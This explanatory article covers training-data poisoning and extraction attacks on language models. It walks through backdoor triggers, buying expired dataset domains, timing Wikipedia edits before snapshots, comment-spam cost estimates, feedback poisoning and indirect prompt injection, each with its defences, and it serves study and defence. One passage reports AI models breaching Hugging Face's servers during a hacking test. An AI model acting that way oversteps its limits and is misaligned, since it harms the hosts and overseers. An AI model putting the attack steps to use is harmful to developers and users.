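# Training-data poisoning and the extraction of undisclosed information from closed AI models

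## What are training-data poisoning and extraction by query?

Training-data poisoning means placing chosen material in the data a machine-learning model learns from, in order to change how the model behaves. Extraction by query means sending inputs to a finished model and using its replies to recover information that the operator keeps private, such as passages of training text or the numbers that make up the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable to both attacks, and neither requires a break-in at the developer.

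Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early target of poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its exchanges with users. Users corrupted its behaviour so badly that Microsoft withdrew it after less than a day. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Tay as the first real-world example of a poisoning attack.

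Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others as an example of extraction from commercial language models. Carlini's team used only queries to work out the models' hidden dimensions (the length of the lists of numbers a model uses in its internal calculations), which outsiders had not known. The team also recovered one layer of the models' parameters, up to mathematical symmetries.

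### How developers build and sell a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process. The scores are determined by the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training consists of adjusting these weights.

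In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would ideally be trained on 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape text from many sources, and no staff could read all of it.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, people first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Other people compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI used their choices to train a separate reward model to score answers. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards answers with high scores. These later stages use far less data than the web text, and the data is of higher quality, but it too may come from many outside contributors.

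Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through a chat page or an API, the interface through which customers' programs send inputs and receive outputs. Besides text, some APIs return token probabilities or several alternative answers, and some let the customer adjust how randomly the model picks tokens or raise the score of a chosen token. These features matter for extraction because a probability given to several decimal places carries much more information about the weights than a word does.

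The operator of a closed production model usually withholds its training data, weights, size and design. The operator usually also hides the system prompt, which is the set of instructions it places before a conversation, and in many cases the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. An operator may withhold training data because it contains personal or copyrighted material, and weights and design because they took a large investment to develop. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model may regard its system prompt as a trade secret.

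### Integrity and confidentiality

Computer security distinguishes between attacks on a system's availability (whether people can use it), its integrity (whether it does what it should) and its confidentiality (whether it keeps its secrets). Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on AI in the same way and add a category for generative models, misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions on outputs. They also note that machine-learning researchers tend to write "privacy" where security engineers write "confidentiality". The older term, "confidentiality", causes less confusion, because a leaked layer of weights would otherwise count as a privacy violation even if it didn't concern any person.

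Poisoning is mainly an attack on integrity. The attacker can add or alter some of the training data but does not control the training itself. Enough bad data can degrade a model for everyone, which is an attack on availability. Researchers more often study narrower attacks, which cause wrong answers to a few chosen questions or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a type of situation. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears, and by clean performance, which is how well the model does on everything else. An attacker wants both to be high, since people are more likely to inspect a model that has visibly got worse.

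To use a backdoor, an attacker normally has to poison the training data and then get the trigger into an input. The attacker can skip the second step by using what Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an identity trigger. The attacker poisons training items that mention, say, a certain person, and users who later ask about that person set off the backdoor themselves.

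Attackers in published experiments often know more about their target than a real attacker would. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box if it falls in between. Someone who plants text on the web in the hope of reaching a closed model is close to the black-box end, because the developer keeps its choice of sources, filters and training procedure secret. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies a type of classifier that predates current neural networks, assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data. The paper acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic but defends it as a worst case, adding that a real attacker could collect a substitute dataset of the same kind. According to Fendley and colleagues, many later papers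 assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand. An outsider may therefore succeed less often than the attackers in these experiments.

Poisoning first harms users, who receive answers that serve someone else's interests. The harm spreads when other firms build products on the same model, because they inherit its flaws without having seen its training data. The developer also loses reputation and has to pay to repair the model.

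Extraction is an attack on confidentiality, and the attacker controls nothing except the queries. Four aims recur:

- Training-data extraction recovers text that the model has memorised, in other words retained closely enough to reproduce.
- Membership inference establishes whether a given text was in the training data. That can be damaging by itself: if a model learned from the records of patients with a rare disease, membership gives away the diagnosis.
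- Model stealing, which the NIST taxonomy lists as model extraction, recovers a model's parameters or design, or produces a copy with similar abilities.
- Prompt extraction recovers the system prompt, or other text in the model's context that the user should not see.

The attacker usually starts with little knowledge, but any knowledge helps. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a model is more likely to complete a passage from its training data when the attacker supplies a more specific and complete opening. The victims are the people whose details are revealed, the owners of copied text, and the operator or its business customers. Other users notice nothing because the attack does not change the model, and any traces are in the operator's logs. Anyone with a copy of stolen weights can also use them for further attacks that require white-box access.

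When a developer trains a model once and then freezes it, poisoning happens before release and extraction after it. But some systems keep learning after release. Tay did, and so did Google's Gmail spam filter, which attackers tried to corrupt at about the same time by sending millions of emails. An attacker can watch such a system, prepare poison based on what they observe, and wait for the next update.

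### Poisoning, retrieval and hidden instructions

People often use "poisoning" for attacks that never touch a model's training. Suppose a manufacturer publishes web pages that falsely claim its heater passed a safety test.

If a developer's crawler collects those pages and the developer trains a model on them, the claim may affect the model's weights. This is called data poisoning. The model may then repeat the claim to people who ask about heaters, without retrieving any web page.

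Even if the developer never trained on the pages, a chatbot that can search the web may still use them. When a user asks about heaters, the search tool fetches one of the pages, and the model bases its answer on it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A separate system finds documents and places them in the model's input, so the falsehood enters the input without changing the weights.

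Finally, the manufacturer might add invisible text instructing any AI system that reads the page to recommend its heater and leave out competitors. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from an instruction in a document. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

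The terms overlap in the literature. Researchers use "knowledge base poisoning" for attacks, such as PoisonedRAG, that slip documents into the collection a retrieval system searches, but the NIST taxonomy classifies knowledge base poisoning as indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy separates attacks by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning involves "training data control", while the other two cases involve "resource control", meaning control of material that the model takes in while running.

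Once the manufacturer's page is gone from the web and from any stored copies, retrieval and injection stop working, but a model that has trained on the page keeps whatever it learned until the developer retrains it or finds a way to remove the effect. A retrieved page can change an answer the same day, while poisoning takes effect only after a training run, which may not include the page. One page can attempt all of these attacks at once, so a bad answer alone does not establish which one took place. An investigator would also need to know what was in the model's input.

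Retrieval and injection attacks are also more recent. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection and related attacks to a change in how companies deploy models, which now read outside data, call tools and carry out actions.

Training-data poisoning is also confused with model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure or the weights and hands the victim a finished model. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use "poisoning" only for tampered data while others include tampered models, although the two require quite different access. An outsider who wants to affect a model that a company trains privately will usually have to tamper with the data.

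### Early history

Both attacks are older than chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from examples which words suggest spam, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter associated those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless, and a focused version of the attack kept a victim from receiving particular emails.

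Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors in 2017 with BadNets, an attack on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and misclassified any image that carried the patch. In one demonstration, the images were stop signs with digitally added stickers. The earliest backdoors in language models closely copied this method, using a rare string such as "cf" in place of the sticker.

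Model stealing began with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, then offered services that trained a model on a customer's data and answered queries to it. The answers included a confidence value as well as a label, and for some models that value gave the game away. Take logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds the results and a constant *β*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

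*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *β*))

Rearranged, this reads

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + *β*

The attacker chose the input **x** and can read *p* from the reply, which leaves *d* weights and one constant unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, cannot be solved with algebra. For these, the team used the confidence values as labels for the different paths through the tree and mapped it path by path.

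The attacks took 650 and 1,485 queries for two models on Amazon's service, and 1,150 and 4,013 for two on BigML's. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and the slowest attack took about 35 minutes. At the lowest charge BigML allowed for paid queries, 4,013 queries would have cost between 40 cents and $20, depending on the subscription. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts on public data, so the attacks harmed no one. The obvious defense, returning labels without confidence values, slowed the attack but did not stop it. Tramèr and colleagues still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries.

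These models were small, and large ones are not as easy to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that later work by Jagielski and others found exact extraction impossible and even recovering a functionally equivalent model computationally intractable. These results concern models in general, so special cases such as logistic regression can still be easy to extract. The results also have little bearing on partial theft, such as the recovery of a single layer by Carlini's team.

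Training language models on web text changed both attacks. Someone poisoning a spam filter had to get mail into one particular training set, whereas pretraining uses web pages that almost anyone can write. Extraction changed because a classifier returns only a label and perhaps a number, while a language model returns text, which can include what it memorised. Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated this by planting "canaries", easily recognised artificial sequences, in a model's training data and then recovering them from the model. Later work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did not need canaries. Researchers prompted the model with many different openings and used membership inference to identify which of its outputs came from its training data.

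## How can an outsider get text into a model's training data?

A web page can poison a model only if a developer collects it and keeps it when cleaning the data. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so, both of which exploit how publishers distribute large datasets.

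Some dataset publishers release only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storing the content would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users then download the content themselves. Other publishers, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, offer a downloadable snapshot, which is a copy of the content at one point in time. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining.

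### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is a list of addresses. An attacker could poison it as follows:

1. The publisher compiles the list while every address still leads to a harmless image.
2. Some website owners later stop paying for their domain names, which go back on sale.
3. The attacker reads the public list, works out which of these domains hold the most images per dollar, and buys them.
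4. The attacker puts new images at the old addresses.
5. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's images with the original captions.

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address. The attacker keeps control of the domain, so they do not need to know when anyone will download the dataset. They cannot rewrite the captions or add addresses to the list, but they can choose domains whose images already have useful captions.

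To measure how much of a dataset was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones had them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

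The attack affects only people who download the dataset after an attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

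In a separate test on their own computers, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with captions. The poison made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, although the captions had not changed. They did not test a text-only language model. The same weakness would exist in any text dataset distributed as a list of addresses, because the pages can change between listing and download. It would not affect a developer that crawls pages and trains on its own stored copies.

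Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

The researchers proposed guarding against this with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher records a hash for each image when compiling the list, and the download software discards any image that no longer matches. The publishers of six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

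Checking images against their original hashes stops this attack completely, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images originally in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of the surviving images. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Hashes also protect only the users who check them. Two older datasets of faces came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

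### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker who can predict when Wikipedia's snapshot program will copy a page can insert a false statement shortly beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so dataset builders use these official snapshots instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false statement inserted at a random time will probably disappear before the program copies the page. If the program copies the page first, the snapshot keeps the statement even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

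The moment turned out to be easy to predict. Snapshots of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published the start time, and the programs' speed varied little from one snapshot to the next. An attacker could therefore estimate the time *tᵢ* at which a program would copy article *i*:

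*tᵢ* ≈ *t₀* + (*tᵢ,prev* − *t₀,prev*)

Here *t₀* is when the current snapshot started, *t₀,prev* is when the previous one started, and *tᵢ,prev* is when the program copied the article for the previous one. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit but not *tᵢ,prev*. If the previous snapshot contains one edit but not the next, the program copied the article between the two. Since it copied articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further.

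Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore time an edit to within roughly an hour. The researchers calculated from 18 months of past edits that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

The researchers then combined the two measurements. An edit must be made early enough to appear in the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers have little time to undo it. For each article, they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest possible one. With the best timing, edits to 6.5% of articles would have succeeded.

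This figure is for an attacker who tries to edit all of English Wikipedia, which editing limits and bans on internet addresses would prevent. But it allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could try repeatedly. The researchers made no edits. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is more predictable.

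Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots:

- Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from a single badly timed edit.
- Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

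Both depend on someone noticing the bad edit, so they work less well for articles that few people watch and do not catch edits that look correct to a human reader. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring the edit. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other government agencies, says the snapshots still took place at known times in May 2025, although the agencies may have been relying on the 2023 paper for this.

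### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but its share of current training data is much smaller. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining dataset. They studied how an attacker can reach web pages beyond Wikipedia by posting in public comment sections, which adds text to other people's pages.

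The attacker in their study runs software that posts comments on a very large number of pages, much as spammers and propagandists already do. The attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the developer's systems. Success therefore depends on chance, and Graf and colleagues estimate the probability that a comment aimed at a page from a web crawl ends up in the training data. They call the method HalfLife and break the probability into three stages:

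*P*(include) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured | injectable) × *P*(not filtered | captured, injectable)

*P*(injectable) is the probability that the page accepts comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 Common Crawl collection for comment software and found signs of it on 3.4%.

*P*(captured | injectable) is the probability that the comment remains after a program converts the page to plain text. Such programs discard menus, page footers and other material they do not classify as main content. The researchers took stored copies of pages, replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones of about 38 words, and ran a text extractor that the builders of Dolma 3 had used. The extractor kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

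The last term is the probability that the page then passes the developer's filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages with comments. A language filter kept 40.4% of what remained, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three steps let through about 5.5% of the pages with comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

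Multiplying the three stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To place *n* poisoned documents in the final dataset, an attacker has to try *n*/*P*(include) pages. Earlier experiments found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and reaching that number takes

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

Most of these attempts would fail at once, because the count includes pages without a comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do if the sites accepted them.

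Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The comparison holds only for an attacker who targets every page in the crawl, but it shows that comments could carry far more poisoned text than Wikipedia, at least in principle.

The filters had little ability to detect poisoned comments. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had survived, but this did not significantly improve the results. The filters assess a page as a whole, so a comment's survival probably depends mostly on the page around it. An attacker may gain more from choosing pages well than from refining the wording.

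The 3.4% figure is probably too high for a real attack. The researchers looked for comment software in stored pages, where they could not see spam filters, moderators or other protection against automated posting. They posted comments only on test sites they had set up, to avoid harming real ones. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment software, only 23% had a form that accepted posts without an account. An attacker who did not register accounts would have to search about 820,000 pages, rather than 190,000, to find enough open forms.

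An attacker's chances at the later stages could be higher or lower with other developers. All the filtering results come from the Dolma 3 pipeline, and another developer might remove comments altogether or apply looser filters. The large commercial laboratories may also crawl different pages from those in Common Crawl. Their filters are secret, which gives them some protection because an attacker cannot test a comment against them in advance, as anyone can with Dolma 3. Developers of models in less widely used languages may be more exposed, because less text is available in those languages and an attacker needs less to make up a given share of it.

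A comment that gets into the dataset may still not change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on poisoned text and found a clear effect after pretraining, but much of it disappeared after post-training, especially in the larger of these models.

### Why advertisements fail

An attacker can also pay for advertisements that put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. Advertising networks choose an advertisement only when a visitor's browser runs a script on the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Nearly all the others contained nothing the researchers could identify as an advertisement.

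Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages with scripts running. Most advertisement slots filled, but about three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of the text the researchers inspected came from an advertiser. It consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray pieces of code.

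These results cover advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and includes as part of its own page. A crawler could collect the text of a sponsored article like that of any other article, but an attacker would have to arrange each one with a publisher, so placing many would be hard.

### What happens when a developer rewrites web text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues added four kinds of poison to pages that had already passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

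| Poison | What the researchers looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by harmful advice | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by harmful advice | Content of the advice | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

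The rewriting model removed most of the odd-looking text, including the triggers, but kept most of the text that read like ordinary statements. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors that rely on a strange word, but poorly against false claims in normal prose.

This also affects the estimate of 190,000 attempts. The threshold of 250 documents comes from experiments with backdoors, which work only if their triggers survive. If a developer rewrote all its web text and only 6.7% of triggers survived, the attacker would need about fifteen times as many attempts. A false claim would lose only about a third of its copies, but the backdoor experiments do not show how many copies such a claim needs.

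### Checking crawled text

Hashes and delayed snapshots do little to protect an ordinary web crawl. Pages change all the time for good reasons, nobody has an agreed original to compare them with, and no editors watch over the whole web. NSA and its partner agencies recommend relying on consensus instead. For example, a developer could trust an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one domain, but it would do less against someone who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections across many websites.

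The agencies advise organisations that cannot properly check crawled data not to use it. Companies that train large language models can hardly follow this advice, because pretraining depends on web text. The agencies also acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods for filtering malicious data at this scale.

Graf and colleagues suggest measures aimed specifically at comments. Text extractors could remove comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive copies of a page and flag newly added comments. Website owners could require accounts, limit how often each user may post, and moderate more closely. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a wide effect. The researchers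 did not test any of these measures. Removing comments would be the simplest, but developers would lose a large amount of genuine conversation.

### User feedback, contractors, code and public hubs

Outsiders can also reach the datasets used in post-training, and user feedback is the route with the most direct experimental evidence. Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some companies later train on these ratings. Users cannot write the model's answers, which seems to limit the danger.

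*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) shows how a user can get a false statement into a model's training data through feedback. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up whenever it produces the false one. Later training on this feedback makes the model more likely to produce the false statement, even for people who ask an ordinary question. The researchers tested this on openly available models with about 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned.

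One of the false statements concerned an invented animal called a wag. When choosing between two descriptions, the trained model picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answers. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model answered from what it had learned in pretraining and did not repeat the false claims. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it produced the false content in only 16% of its answers.

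Insecure code was an exception. After training on the original mixture of 2,000 examples, the model wrote code with a chosen security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace a fact it has learned. Users may also be least likely to notice the change in code, because a program with this flaw still runs.

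The experiment did not involve a commercial company's feedback system. A company may discard suspicious ratings or limit how much one account can contribute, but outsiders cannot see whether it does. The NSA treats the risk as real in its guidance and says that feedback needs the same security as other training data.

Contractors who write or rate example answers have more control than users, because they can supply both the question and the answer. Hillel and colleagues cite several studies in which poisoned examples of this kind changed a model's behaviour. These studies support the claim that a dishonest contractor could do harm, but because they generally gave the attacker access to the data from the start, they did not test whether one could get past a company's hiring and quality checks.

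As on the web, anyone can publish in public code repositories, and developers of coding models collect what is published. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) argues that an attacker could disguise poisoned code as a legitimate repository or dataset. The paper's experiments concern a program for detecting poisoned code already in a dataset, and do not measure how much planted code a developer would collect. None of the studies described here provides an estimate for this route like that of Graf and colleagues.

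Public hubs for sharing datasets and models offer a shorter route, because developers download from them to train models. In July 2026, attackers broke into one of these hubs, Hugging Face, by uploading a dataset that exploited flaws in the company's processing software and ran malicious code on its servers, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities.

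The Hugging Face breach was an attack on the hub's computers, not data poisoning, because no model had to learn from the dataset for it to work. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered its public models or datasets. But the breach shows that an uploaded file can give an outsider access to a hub's internal systems. An intruder with enough access might be able to change datasets that other developers trust.

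Hubs also distribute models that may already be poisoned. The NSA guidance recommends asking dataset and model providers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A provider that has not detected the poison can still honestly certify a poisoned product.

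## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

The estimate of 190,000 comments in the previous section is based on the finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, assumed that the attacker could poison 0.1% of the pretraining data.

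If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large models look safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 training tokens for each parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. At 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, it would take about 6.5 million.

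### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset size, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

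The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. An attacker could use such a backdoor to disable a model whenever it read a page containing the trigger. This backdoor also suited the experiment because researchers can observe gibberish in a model that has only been pretrained. Many other backdoors, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, are hard to measure before further training.

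To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text with an increase that large was noticeably worse.

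The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results were similar across all four sizes.

Souly and colleagues give the average length of a poisoned document as 1,680 tokens, so the attacker contributed

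250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and the share of the largest dataset was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as high, yet the attack worked no better. The average length of the poisoned documents seems inconsistent with the recipe for making them, which would produce shorter ones. If the documents were shorter, the shares would be even smaller.

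The number of poisoned documents a model had trained on was a good predictor of when the backdoor appeared. Perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest model. This may explain why attacks with only 100 poisoned documents failed.

Comparing models of different sizes cannot show whether clean data dilutes poison, because the larger models were also trained on more data. If larger models need fewer examples to learn, this could hide some dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data are a better test because model size is fixed. In these runs, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. However, they cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

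### How the poison is spread through training

The researchers next tried a different backdoor on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and added text that switched from English to German after a trigger. They calculated the attack success rate over individual outputs.

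The proportion of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attacks had similar success rates on models that had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though some had been trained on far more clean text.

The model also needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when the researchers put more of them in each batch. A batch is a group of training examples that the model processes together, averaging the corrections from all of them to make a single update to its weights, called a gradient step.

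Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. Fifty poisoned examples produce only one step if they are all in the same batch, but fifty steps if each is in a different batch. In one test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the attack became strong after only four steps, which at 1,024 examples per batch took about 4,100 poisoned examples. This fits the hypothesis, although the researchers did not test it directly.

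An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot control which ones end up in the same training batch. But a few hundred documents scattered at random through billions of tokens will rarely share a batch, so the attacker gets the more efficient arrangement, with poisoned documents spread across batches.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers continued for at least 1,700 steps without poison, and the attack's success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison earlier. They had only three such comparisons and did not draw a general rule from them. A poisoned Pythia model also scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have given a developer reason to suspect the backdoor.

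### The number needed in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples planted a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

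They repeated the German backdoor on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an API. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The researchers then searched for a formula that fitted the results. For a dataset of *n* examples of which *β* are poisoned, they obtained

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

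Under this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed does grow with the dataset, but extremely slowly. To keep the success rate the same when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker has to add

ln(ln 50,000 / ln 500) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5 poisoned examples.

The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data and that small changes to the experiments could produce a different formula. The calculation still illustrates what "near-constant" means here, since the attacker needs only a handful of extra examples when the training data grows a hundredfold.

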